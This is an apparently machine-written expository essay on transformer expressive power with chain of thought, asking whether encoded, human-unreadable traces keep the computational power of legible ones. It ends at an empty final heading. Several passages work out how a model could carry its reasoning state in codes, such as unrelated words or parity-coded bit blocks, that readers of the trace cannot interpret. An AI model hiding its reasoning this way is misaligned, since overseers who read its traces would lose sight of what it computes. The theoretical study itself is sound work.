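# Whether encoded chains of thought keep the expressive power proved for legible ones

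## Chains of thought, constant-depth circuits and what counts as an encoding

A large language model writes its answers one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before it answers a hard question, a current model usually writes a lot of other text in which it tries a method, notes an intermediate result, finds a mistake and starts again. This text is called the model's chain of thought, or trace for short. The technique spread after researchers at Google showed in 2022 that models working step by step could solve problems they had seemed unable to solve, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024).

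People also read traces to check on a model, so a trace has two uses, and it can serve one without serving the other. It has to hold the state, meaning the information about earlier steps that later steps of the computation require, for the model to use it, and it has to make sense for a person to check it. Since 2023 computer scientists have proved that a trace enlarges the range of problems a model can solve. Understanding how an unreadable trace might affect that gain first requires knowing what a model can solve without a trace, and the answer comes from circuit complexity theory.

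### One forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes how they work in a form that suits proofs. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors.

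Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Every position *i* multiplies its vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at *i* and the key at *j* together give a score for how much the token at *j* matters at *i*:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

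Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The right-hand formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Position *i* then receives the weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, *i* can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, using the same small formula at every position. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

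A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. A trace is the sequence of tokens added when the model repeats this many times before answering.

Within a layer, all positions do their work at the same time, so a calculation can build on an earlier result only if that result came from a lower layer. A model with a hundred layers therefore gets about a hundred rounds of dependent work per forward pass, whether the question is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. A longer question only adds work to each round. If every written token is interpretable, the layers also limit the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of its longest computation between interpretable points. The design has a practical motive, since according to Quanta Magazine, parallel work spreads easily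 over many processors, which made it feasible to train very large models.

### Circuits and their classes

Theorists study parallel computation of this kind with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes *n* bits as input and passes them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT until a final gate outputs 0 or 1. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) explains that depth corresponds to running time on an idealized, fully parallel computer. The paper gives the example of a circuit that tests whether a string of five bits contains two 1s in a row. The circuit has four AND gates, one for each pair of neighbouring bits, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. For *n* bits the same design needs *n* − 1 AND gates, but the depth is still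 two.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. Theorists usually also require the family to be uniform, meaning that some simple procedure can write out the circuit for any given *n*. Without this requirement, a family could contain answers that no computer could compute. Circuit complexity classes group problems by the circuits that solve them. In the three classes below, the number of gates may grow polynomially with *n*, which means no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

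| Class | Depth or time | Gates | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Does the string contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | Constant depth | The same, plus MAJORITY | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log *n* | AND and OR with two inputs each, and NOT | Does a sequence of rearrangements of five objects restore their original order? |
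| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary computer | None; the class has a definition by running time | Given a circuit and its input bits, what is the output? |

The example for NC1 is the S5 word problem, which asks for the combined effect of a sequence of *n* rearrangements of five objects. S5 is the set of all 120 such rearrangements. Applying them one at a time takes *n* consecutive steps. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs into single rearrangements, halving the list each round, so 1,024 rearrangements become one in ten rounds. Because there are only 120 possible rearrangements, a small fixed circuit can combine each pair, and the whole computation fits in logarithmic depth. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is complete for NC1, meaning that constant-depth circuits can translate any NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would therefore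 be the same class.

Evaluating a given circuit plays the same role for P. Working through the gates in order takes time roughly proportional to their number. One can skip ahead with rearrangements, but nobody has found a general way to do so with circuits.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Only the first of these containments has been proved strict. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute MAJORITY. Nearly everyone in the field believes that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and smaller than P, but nobody had proved either when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 differs from P as an open question in August 2026.

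AI systems have settled many old problems in complexity theory since then, so the status is worth checking. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof that VP differs from VNP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported. That result does not affect the question here, because VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not separate TC0 from NC1 or from P, since all three lie inside P.

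Another November result is more relevant because it concerns Boolean circuits. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed, in a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, a proof that any circuit that detects duplicates in a list needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive constant *a*. Earlier bounds of this sort were only linear. Separating TC0 from P, though, requires a problem in P that no constant-depth circuit with polynomially many gates can solve. Detecting duplicates cannot be that problem, because such a circuit can compare all pairs of entries at once and take the OR of the results.

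Such a proof looks far off, judging by what is known about depth-two threshold circuits, the simplest kind. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, showed that these circuits need nearly *n*³ wires for a problem from a class far larger than P.

### The ceiling on an immediate answer

The proof of the upper bounds converts a transformer's forward pass into a constant-depth circuit, one with a fixed number of levels. It builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connects these circuits. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, the combined circuit has constant depth too. The gates it needs depend on the kind of attention and on the precision, which is the number of bits the model keeps for each number.

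Transformers that answer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0 if their precision grows like log *n* for a text of *n* tokens (about 20 bits for a million tokens). The circuits need threshold gates because attention averages up to *n* numbers, which AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do at constant depth. Merrill and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for saturated attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the positions with the highest score. Later proofs, which Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, extend it to the softmax attention of real models. If the precision stays constant however long the text is, the bound tightens to AC0. A head can then no longer attend evenly to a long text, because a weight of 1/*n* eventually rounds to zero.

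Most of these theorems are about encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to every other. They also hold for text-generating models, because a circuit can easily simulate ignoring later positions. The upper bounds are also nearly tight, since transformers whose vectors may grow polynomially with input length can solve every problem in AC0 at constant precision and every problem in TC0 at logarithmic precision.

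Limited precision is essential here. Merrill and colleagues also considered transformers that compute with fractions of unlimited precision and whose internal functions may be almost anything, so long as the output is not much longer than the input. Such a transformer can recognize any set of bit strings, because attention can pack the whole input into one position and a single function can then decide whether the string belongs to the set. This result depends on the unrealistic assumptions, and the same group regards saturated attention with ordinary floating-point numbers as the better model of practical transformers.

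No transformer with constant precision and no trace can compute MAJORITY at every length, and this is proved unconditionally. The claim that no log-precision transformer can solve the S5 word problem without a trace depends on the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1. Proofs since 2023 show that transformers with a trace can do more, up to solving every problem in P when the trace has polynomial length, but the claim that this exceeds the ceiling without a trace depends on the same assumption.

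Both bounds also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas practical texts have a maximum length. Merging rearrangements in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,024 of them and twenty for about a million, so a model with many layers may well be able to solve the S5 word problem at every length anyone will try. Evaluating circuits looks harder, because no such shortcut is known. The theorems therefore do not identify everyday questions that a model must fail without a chain of thought.

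### Encoded traces and their readers

An encoded trace carries the state in a form that its intended reader cannot interpret. For example, a model working through the S5 word problem might write down the current order of the five objects after each rearrangement, such as "B A C D E", which anyone can follow. If the model instead writes one of 120 unrelated words, each standing for one order, the trace holds the same information, but a person without the word list cannot read it. The text need not look odd, since the words could form passable sentences about something else. To continue its work, the model has to decode each word, usually within its next forward pass and with the same few layers that do the rest of the computing.

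Whether a trace is encoded depends on the reader. A person knows the language but has limited patience. A program that sees only the text can compare millions of traces and find regularities that no person would notice, so it could probably decode the 120 words above quickly. Its running time has to be limited, because otherwise it could try every possible key to a code. A program that also has the model's weights can rerun the model from any point, change a token and observe the effect on the answer, or examine the vectors inside each layer. It can decode anything the model can by running the same computation. Explaining the result in terms that a person understands is a separate task and may be hard.

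Circuit theory addresses only the expressive power of encoded traces, meaning whether some setting of the weights could make them work. Quanta Magazine describes the approach as treating the transformer as a programmable computer, with a theorist free to choose every weight. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, so it may never reach a solution that exists in theory. Impossibility results do apply to trained models, because training cannot find weights that do not exist, but they rule out only solving a problem correctly on every input. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University points out in the same article that a model may handle special cases of a hard problem well.

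Transformers occasionally learn in training what theory proves they can compute. Merrill and colleagues proved that saturated transformers can compute MAJORITY and then trained transformers that learned to do it. The same success is not guaranteed for an elaborate code, because the model would have to learn to write and decode it as well as learn the task.

A trace's legibility is separate from how easily a model can use or learn it. A trace that is easy to use and learn can still mean nothing to a person, and a model can write a readable trace but get the answer wrong. For each way of making a trace unreadable, the question is whether the model can still solve every problem it could solve with a legible one.

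## The readable case: how the proofs use written tokens

Most of what theorists know about the power of traces comes from two constructions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes transformers that imitate a Turing machine and write one token for each step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers that evaluate a Boolean circuit and write one token for each gate. Both constructions use the trace as memory. Each forward pass does a small, fixed amount of work and writes down the result for later passes to read. The S5 word problem is a simple example of a task that can be solved this way.

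### Composing 1,000 rearrangements

Suppose a question lists 1,000 rearrangements of the objects A, B, C, D and E and asks whether applying them in order returns the objects to their original order. For each rearrangement, the model writes one token that stands for the order reached so far, called a partial product. If the first rearrangement swaps the first two objects, the first token stands for B A C D E. If the second moves the first object to the end, the second token stands for A C D E B. After the thousandth token, the model only has to check whether the order is A B C D E again.

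There are 120 possible orders, so the trace needs 120 different tokens, each carrying log₂ 120 ≈ 7 bits of information. The model computes the next token from the current order, which is in the last token, and the next rearrangement, which is in the question. A feed-forward network can store the result for every combination in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The number of layers therefore stays the same whether the list has 1,000 rearrangements or a million, and only the number of forward passes grows.

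Finding the right rearrangement is the less obvious part. At step 400 the model has to retrieve item 400 from the question, so it has to compute which step it is on and match that number to a position in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal do this with what they call the layer-norm hash, which they also use in their Turing machine construction.

### The layer-norm hash

Attention computes averages, and a model can use an average to count. Suppose a position spreads its attention evenly over *k* tokens, one of which is a marker at the start of the text. If the marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, the average is 1/*k*. The model can compute 1/*i* this way for the *i*th item in the question's list and for the *i*th token in the trace. Item 400 and step 400 therefore get the same number, 1/400.

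The model now needs an attention score that is highest when two numbers are equal. Multiplying the numbers does not work, because 1/400 times 1/*j* is always largest for the first item. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that shifts a vector's entries so that they average zero and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the four numbers *x*, *y*, −*x* and −*y*, which already average zero:

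$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\; y,\; -x,\; -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}$$

To compare two numbers *q* and *k*, attention takes the inner product of their hashes:

$$\phi(q,1)\cdot\phi(k,1) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

This score is 1 if *q* equals *k* and less than 1 otherwise, because $(q^2+1)(k^2+1)$ exceeds $(qk+1)^2$ by exactly $(q-k)^2$. Attention that puts all its weight on the highest score therefore retrieves only the matching item.

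The hash also cancels common denominators. It depends only on a vector's direction, and dividing both entries of (*x*, 1) by *i* shortens the vector without changing its direction, so φ(*x*/*i*, 1/*i*) equals φ(*x*, 1). This matters because attention produces averages, and averages taken at different positions have different denominators.

With this tool, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton on an input of *n* symbols by writing *n* + 1 tokens. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states according to a table. The problems such machines can solve are called the regular languages. The S5 word problem is one of them, and an automaton with 120 states solves it, so a transformer can solve it for 1,000 rearrangements by writing 1,001 tokens.

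### One token per Turing machine step

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Like a finite automaton, it has a fixed set of internal states, but it also has one or more tapes, endless rows of cells that each hold one symbol. Each tape has a head positioned over one cell. At every step, the machine reads the symbols under its heads and uses a fixed table to determine its next state, the symbols to write and the direction each head moves.

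The contents of the tapes can grow without limit, so no single token can hold them. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes only the changes. Each token records the internal state the machine has just entered, the symbols it has written and the moves of its heads. For any given machine there are only finitely many combinations of these, so a fixed vocabulary is enough. The first three steps of a machine with one tape might look like this:

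| Step | Head is on cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | Right |
| 2 | 1 | b | Right |
| 3 | 2 | c | Left |

The tokens contain the last two columns and the internal state, but they do not contain the cell number. For the fourth step, the model has to find out which symbol is now under the head:

1. One attention head averages the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The moves add up to 1, so the machine's head is on cell 1. The average has the length of the text as its denominator, which the layer-norm hash cancels.
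2. Another attention head uses the hash to search for earlier steps at which the machine was on cell 1. If there are several, the model needs the most recent one, because later symbols overwrite earlier ones. The construction therefore gives older tokens a slightly lower score, with a penalty too small to outweigh a mismatch between cells. Here the search finds step 2.
3. The model retrieves the symbol that step 2 wrote, which is b.

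If the machine has never visited the cell, no earlier token matches exactly. The network detects this by comparing the hash it retrieved with the one it searched for, and it treats the cell as blank. It reads the machine's input from the question in a similar way. A feed-forward network then looks up the internal state and the symbols in the machine's table, and the model writes the next token.

A machine that runs for *t* steps therefore needs *t* tokens, plus one for each symbol of its output. The same weights work for every input length, which makes the construction uniform. It does rest on several assumptions:

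- **Saturated attention.** Only the positions with the highest score get any weight.
- **Strict masking.** Each position can draw only on earlier positions, whereas in an ordinary text-generating model it can also draw on itself. The Turing machine theorem needs this, but the one about automata does not.
- **Projected pre-norm.** Real transformers usually normalize the whole vector that enters a layer. The construction first multiplies the vector by a matrix, so that the layer can normalize a chosen part of it. The hash depends on this.
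- **Logarithmic precision.** The length that counts here is that of question and trace together.

### One token per gate

Li and colleagues start from a Boolean circuit and number its gates so that every gate comes after the gates that feed it. The model writes each gate's output in that order, using a vocabulary of 0 and 1.

Their example is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. The first gate applies NOT to the first input, and the second applies AND to that result and the second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate, which is the answer.

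The model gets the wiring of the circuit from its position encodings, the vectors that a transformer adds to each token to mark its place in the text. At each position, this vector contains the type of the next gate and the binary addresses of its two inputs. With about a million inputs and gates in total, an address takes 20 bits and the whole vector has 66 entries.

Two layers are enough. Attention in the first layer fetches the value *a* of the next gate's first input, and attention in the second layer fetches the value *b* of its second input. A feed-forward network then computes

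$$\max(1-a-c,\,0) + \max(a+b+c-2,\,0)$$

where *c* is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. For a NOT gate the formula gives 1 − *a*, and for an AND gate it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Circuits can build every other gate from these two.

Attention has to fetch exactly one value each time, and Li and colleagues achieve this with ordinary softmax and a constant number of bits. A matching address gets a score of zero, while any other address gets a score so negative that its exponential rounds to zero, which makes the selection exact.

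In a circuit, the output of a gate at depth 500 depends on a chain of 500 gates, and a two-layer transformer cannot compute such a chain in one pass. But once the model has written a gate's value as a token, that value enters the next pass at the bottom layer, like a token of the question. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the value's depth to zero. Two layers can therefore evaluate a circuit of any depth, as long as the trace has room for one token per gate.

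For the 1,000 rearrangements, a circuit can store the current order in seven bits and update those bits with a fixed number of gates per rearrangement. The trace is longer than one that uses a single token per partial product, but only by a constant factor.

The two constructions store the program in different places. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer stores the machine's table in its feed-forward network, and the table does not change with input length. Li and colleagues' construction spells out the entire circuit in the position encodings. Each input length has its own circuit and therefore its own transformer, which makes the result non-uniform.

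### What a longer trace adds

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) tokens of trace on an input of length *n*. TIME(*t*) and SPACE(*t*) are the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of steps, or of tape cells, proportional to *t*. The Turing machine construction gives the lower bound, and two further arguments give upper bounds:

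$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(n^2+t(n)^2)$$

The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. Both upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. For the time bound, the machine runs *n* + *t* forward passes, each comparing a query with at most *n* + *t* keys. For the memory bound, it stores only the tokens of the trace and recomputes everything else as needed. A forward pass takes only logarithmic memory because it lies in TC0.

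The upper bounds hold for any trace of *t* tokens, whatever the tokens are, and do not need strict masking or projected pre-norm. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that improving either the lower bound or the memory bound by more than a factor of log *t* would be a major advance in complexity theory.

| Trace length | Merrill and Sabharwal: one transformer for all input lengths | Li and colleagues: one transformer per input length |
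|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | Nothing outside L | Nothing outside AC0 at constant precision, or outside TC0 at logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages and all other linear-time problems | All regular languages and every problem that circuits with about *n* gates can solve |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*. It contains TC0 and NC1, so the S5 word problem is in L, and Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not rule out solving it with a logarithmic trace. The bound by Li and colleagues rules this out if TC0 differs from NC1. Their bound holds because a circuit can try every possible short trace in parallel, although at logarithmic precision they prove it only for fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also say they know of no concrete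 problem for which a logarithmic trace helps.

The clear gain begins with linear traces, which are enough for the S5 word problem. With about *n*² tokens, a transformer can run a standard search algorithm to decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Polynomial traces also cover problems that are complete for P, such as evaluating a given circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal call their result for polynomial traces the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

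P/poly, the non-uniform counterpart of P, contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. The extra power comes from choosing a new transformer for each input length. A real model has one set of weights, so the result for P is more informative.

These results prove a gain unconditionally only at constant precision. At logarithmic precision, they assume that TC0 is smaller than P or P/poly.

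### Softmax attention and limited precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs attention that picks out the best match, however slightly it outscores the others, while real models use softmax, which gives some weight to every position. For example, if the Turing machine's head is on cell 100, a token for cell 100 scores exactly 1 and a token for cell 101 scores about 0.999999995. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the second score rounds to 1, making the two cells indistinguishable.

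*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a trace of unlimited length can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve. The proof avoids the search for a matching cell by having the transformers simulate counter machines, which have no tape. A counter machine has a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Softmax attention is good at counting, so a model can compute a counter's value from the tokens in its trace that raised or lowered it.

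With masking alone, the result covers only inputs that use a single letter and some other restricted kinds, and the counting programs in the proof cannot recognize palindromes. To cover arbitrary inputs, Jiang and colleagues add relative position encodings, which adjust the attention score between two tokens according to where the tokens are relative to each other. They also show that an idealized training procedure would find such transformers from short examples, and that these transformers would work on inputs of any length.

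Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a counter machine can take exponentially longer than the Turing machine it imitates, and the trace grows accordingly. Jiang and colleagues' theorem therefore shows what softmax transformers can compute with unlimited time, but not that they can compute everything in P with polynomial-length traces.

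Brösamle and Eckstein keep the trace short by using a larger model, whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it has to handle. Their transformers use softmax and round their numbers. The trace again has one token per Turing machine step, and at regular intervals the model also writes out the head positions in binary. The total number of tokens remains proportional to the number of steps. Inside the network, almost every number is −1, 0 or 1, which keeps the attention scores well apart. The researchers calculate that the 16-bit format common in practice is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

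They also tested which theory better predicts training results by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles, writing out a standard search algorithm step by step. Models with six layers did badly when the training traces ran to 16,384 tokens. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits, as earlier theory suggests, made almost no difference. Adding two layers solved the problem, as their own theory suggests. The test covers only one task and one family of small models, but it is evidence that precision was not what limited performance.

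The same paper covers models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. In the proof, the summary contains the Turing machine's internal state, tape contents and head positions. The model's size then depends on how much memory the computation uses and no longer on its running time. A 12-layer Sudoku model that worked this way was trained only on puzzles with traces of up to 4,096 tokens, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which needed one to nine million tokens.

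### A lower bound without unproved assumptions

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a trace helps on a particular task without assuming anything about TC0, and their result is not limited to constant precision. The task is a chain of *L* lookups. The question contains *L* functions, written out as tables, and a query with one entry $w_\ell$ for each function. In simplified form, the model has to compute

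$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \ldots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

The question lists the tables in reverse order, so the table for the last lookup comes first. Because of masking, the positions holding the table for the second lookup cannot access the result of the first. The model has to perform the lookups one after another from the end of the text, and each uses a layer.

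Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers cannot do this unless its width grows like some fixed power of *n*. Width here means the number of attention heads times the head size times the bits per number. With a trace, one layer of far smaller width is enough. The model writes *i*₁, then looks up and writes *i*₂, and so on, reaching the answer after *L* tokens.

The proof treats the parts of the question as players who exchange messages of limited length, with one round of messages per layer. It shows that after *L* rounds the last player may still have received the same messages for inputs with different answers. The argument depends on masking, because if every position could attend to every other, a number of layers proportional to log *L* would be enough, much as merging neighbouring rearrangements in pairs shortens the S5 problem.

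The result is narrower than the conditional ones because the task changes with the number of layers, and one more layer makes it easy without any trace. By contrast, if TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve the S5 word problem without a trace. The bound is also too weak to limit real models in practice. It rules out widths up to *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*), which is about 2.4 for a single layer and a million tokens, and real models are thousands of times wider.

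### An early experiment with S5

Li and colleagues also tested whether small transformers could learn the tasks that their theory covers. For the S5 problem, the question spelled out each rearrangement as five digits between parentheses, which takes seven tokens, and the model had to give the combined rearrangement as five digits. They trained models of various depths from scratch on up to 64 million freshly generated examples, in three settings:

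- In the **base** setting, the model learned only to give the final answer.
- In the **hint** setting, it also learned to predict the partial products at positions within the question, but it could not read its predictions back.
- In the **cot** setting, it learned to write the partial products as a trace and then continue from them.

A model trained on traces gets many more correct intermediate results than one trained on answers alone, which could explain an improvement without any gain in expressive power. The hint setting controls for this by giving models the same intermediate results but no extra forward passes in which to use them.

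Models without a trace scored about 20% in most cases, the same as random guessing among five digits. Only the models with a trace solved the task well. Their test was slightly stricter, since an example counted as correct only if the model predicted every token of the trace. The occasional right answer reached through a faulty trace was therefore marked wrong.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for two other tasks that seem to require many consecutive steps, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. A trace helped most in models with few layers. On addition modulo 7, which parallel circuits can do easily, shallow models in the hint setting also did well at moderate lengths. The results fit the theory, but they do not prove that the models without a trace lacked the expressive power, since training may have failed to find the right weights. The experiments also date from 2024 and used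 small models with a single task each, so the 20% figure does not indicate what current language models can do.

A person could read the traces in these experiments because Li and colleagues wrote the training traces in the same notation as the questions. The theorems do not require readable traces. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a distinct token for each possible change to the machine. The circuit construction needs only 0 and 1, so its trace is a long string of bits that a person could not interpret without a diagram of the circuit.

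## What a trace must preserve

In the circuit construction each token is the output of one gate, and in the Turing machine construction each token describes one step. An encoded trace contains neither in plain form, so those two proofs do not settle whether it keeps the same expressive power. Li and colleagues also proved a more general theorem, in which a single token can be the result of a much larger calculation. That theorem implies a condition under which an encoded trace keeps its power, and two short arguments about circuits show when a trace adds no power.

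### When an encoded trace is as good as a readable one

The general theorem is about transformers whose precision grows like log *n* and whose width, here the number of entries in each vector, may grow polynomially. With *T* tokens of trace, they can solve exactly the problems that circuits with about *T* gates can solve, if each gate may compute any function in TC0:

$$\mathsf{CoT}[T(n),\ \mathrm{poly}(n),\ \log n] = \mathsf{SIZE}^{\mathsf{TC}^0}[1+T(n)]$$

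The brackets on the left contain the trace length, the width and the precision. The extra gate on the right produces the answer.

A lemma in the same paper puts this in terms of tokens. Write *x* for the question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the tokens that follow it. A problem is in the class if there are polynomial-size circuits $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, all within the same constant depth, such that

$$y_i = C_i(x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

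and the last token is the answer. Every token may therefore be any TC0 function of the question and all the tokens before it.

Half of the proof is immediate, because each forward pass is itself a TC0 computation. For the other half, Li and colleagues build a transformer that collects the whole text in one vector and evaluates the circuit there:

1. Each token enters as a 0 or a 1, together with a vector that marks its position by having a 1 in one entry and 0 in all the others.
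2. A feed-forward network moves the token's value into an entry reserved for that position.
3. An attention layer adds up these vectors, so the current position now holds the entire question and trace.
4. The remaining feed-forward networks evaluate the circuit level by level.

To compute a MAJORITY gate, a feed-forward network adds 1 for every input that is 1 and subtracts 1 for every input that is 0. If the total is *a*, then max(*a*, 0) − max(*a* − 1, 0) equals 1 when *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. AND and OR gates work similarly.

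Li and colleagues do not discuss encodings, so the next step is an inference from their theorem. Let *F* be the function that computes the next state from the current one and the question, *E* the function that encodes a state, and *D* the function that recovers it from the trace. The model then has to write

$$y_{t+1} = E\big(F(D(x, y_1, \ldots, y_t),\, x)\big)$$

If *D*, *F* and *E* are all in TC0, connecting their circuits gives a deeper circuit that still has constant depth. By the theorem, some transformer produces this encoded trace and reaches the same answers as with the readable one.

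If a code uses *k* tokens per state, the trace becomes *k* times as long. In each of the *k* passes, the model can decode the last complete code word, redo the step and write the next token of the new code word. Repeating the step is not a problem, because every pass can do the same amount of work.

For the S5 word problem, a code might replace each of the seven bits that describe the current order with a block of 100 bits. The block contains an odd number of 1s if the original bit is 1 and an even number if it is 0, and a fixed rule chooses the pattern. Each order then takes 700 tokens, so 1,000 rearrangements take 700,000. To read an order, the model only has to count the 1s in seven blocks, but a person would see a long string of bits.

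The model's precision limits which codes it can read in one pass. Li and colleagues prove the same theorem for constant precision with AC0 in place of TC0, and no AC0 circuit can compute whether a string of growing length has an odd number of 1s. The model could still read blocks of 100 bits in one pass because their length is fixed, but it would have to spread the counting over several passes if the blocks grew in proportion to the question.

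### What the encoding can cost

The transformers in the general theorem are very wide. For about a million inputs and gates, the gate-by-gate construction needed vectors with 66 entries, while the general construction needs more than three million for a text of that length, plus more for the decoding circuit. Simple codes do not need this width. If the model writes one of 120 unrelated words for each order of the five objects, its feed-forward network only has to store a different table of 14,400 entries.

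Width can matter for more demanding codes. Li and colleagues prove that at any fixed polynomial trace length, such as *n*² tokens, polynomially wide transformers can solve problems that transformers of logarithmic width cannot. This is because a narrow transformer with *n*² tokens is equivalent to a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of *n*, and there are too few circuits of that size to compute every function in AC0. A wide transformer can compute any AC0 function in one pass. The difference disappears if the trace can be any polynomial length, because narrow transformers can then evaluate every polynomial-size circuit one gate at a time.

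A narrow model could do its decoding in the trace. But the trace would then contain the decoding circuit's outputs, including the state that the code was meant to hide. The model would have to encode those outputs too, with a code simple enough to decode in a single pass.

Blank tokens might avoid this problem. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that one transformer with fixed weights can compute any function in uniform TC0 if polynomially many blanks follow the question. Each blank gives the model another position to compute in, in parallel with the others. For example, a model can check every pair of tokens in a text of length *n* by using *n*² blanks, one for each pair. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that with logarithmic precision and enough blanks, greater width adds no expressive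 power. Both papers put the blanks before a single answer. Inserting them before each token of an encoded trace looks feasible, but neither paper proves that it works.

These extra tokens add to the length of the trace, which limits what a model can solve. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), transformers can solve strictly more problems with *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) tokens than with *r*(*n*), for any ε above zero and any well-behaved *r*(*n*) of at least *n*. Simulating transformers on Turing machines and the reverse gives only a coarser result, that transformers can solve more problems with *t*⁹ tokens than with *t*. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues show that if one small increase in length didn't let transformers solve more problems, the next wouldn't either. Repeating this step would eventually contradict the coarser result.

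This measure of expressive power ignores constant factors, so a code that uses a constant number of tokens per state loses none. A code can lose expressive power if the number of tokens per state grows with the question's length, *n*. For example, a trace of *n*² tokens that uses *n* tokens per state holds only *n* states, and a readable trace of *n* tokens cannot solve every problem that a readable trace of *n*² tokens can.

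The theorem also implies that a trace slightly longer than *n* tokens lets transformers of fixed size solve problems that none of them can solve by answering at once. This follows because answering at once is no more powerful than first writing *n* tokens, and it requires no assumption about TC0. However, the proof does not show that S5 or any other familiar problem is among those gained.

Another drawback of the general theorem is that, like the gate-by-gate construction, it is non-uniform. Svete and colleagues give an extreme example of what this allows. Suppose an input of *N* identical symbols stands for the question of whether the *N*th Turing machine in some list ever halts. No computer can answer this for every *N*, but a non-uniform family can, because each member only needs to store one answer.

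Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a Turing machine to generate the weights from the input length, which limits traces of polynomial length to exactly the problems in P. An encoded trace meets this requirement only if its code follows a computable rule, as the blocks of 100 bits do, so a word list that keeps growing with no pattern would not qualify.

### When a trace adds nothing

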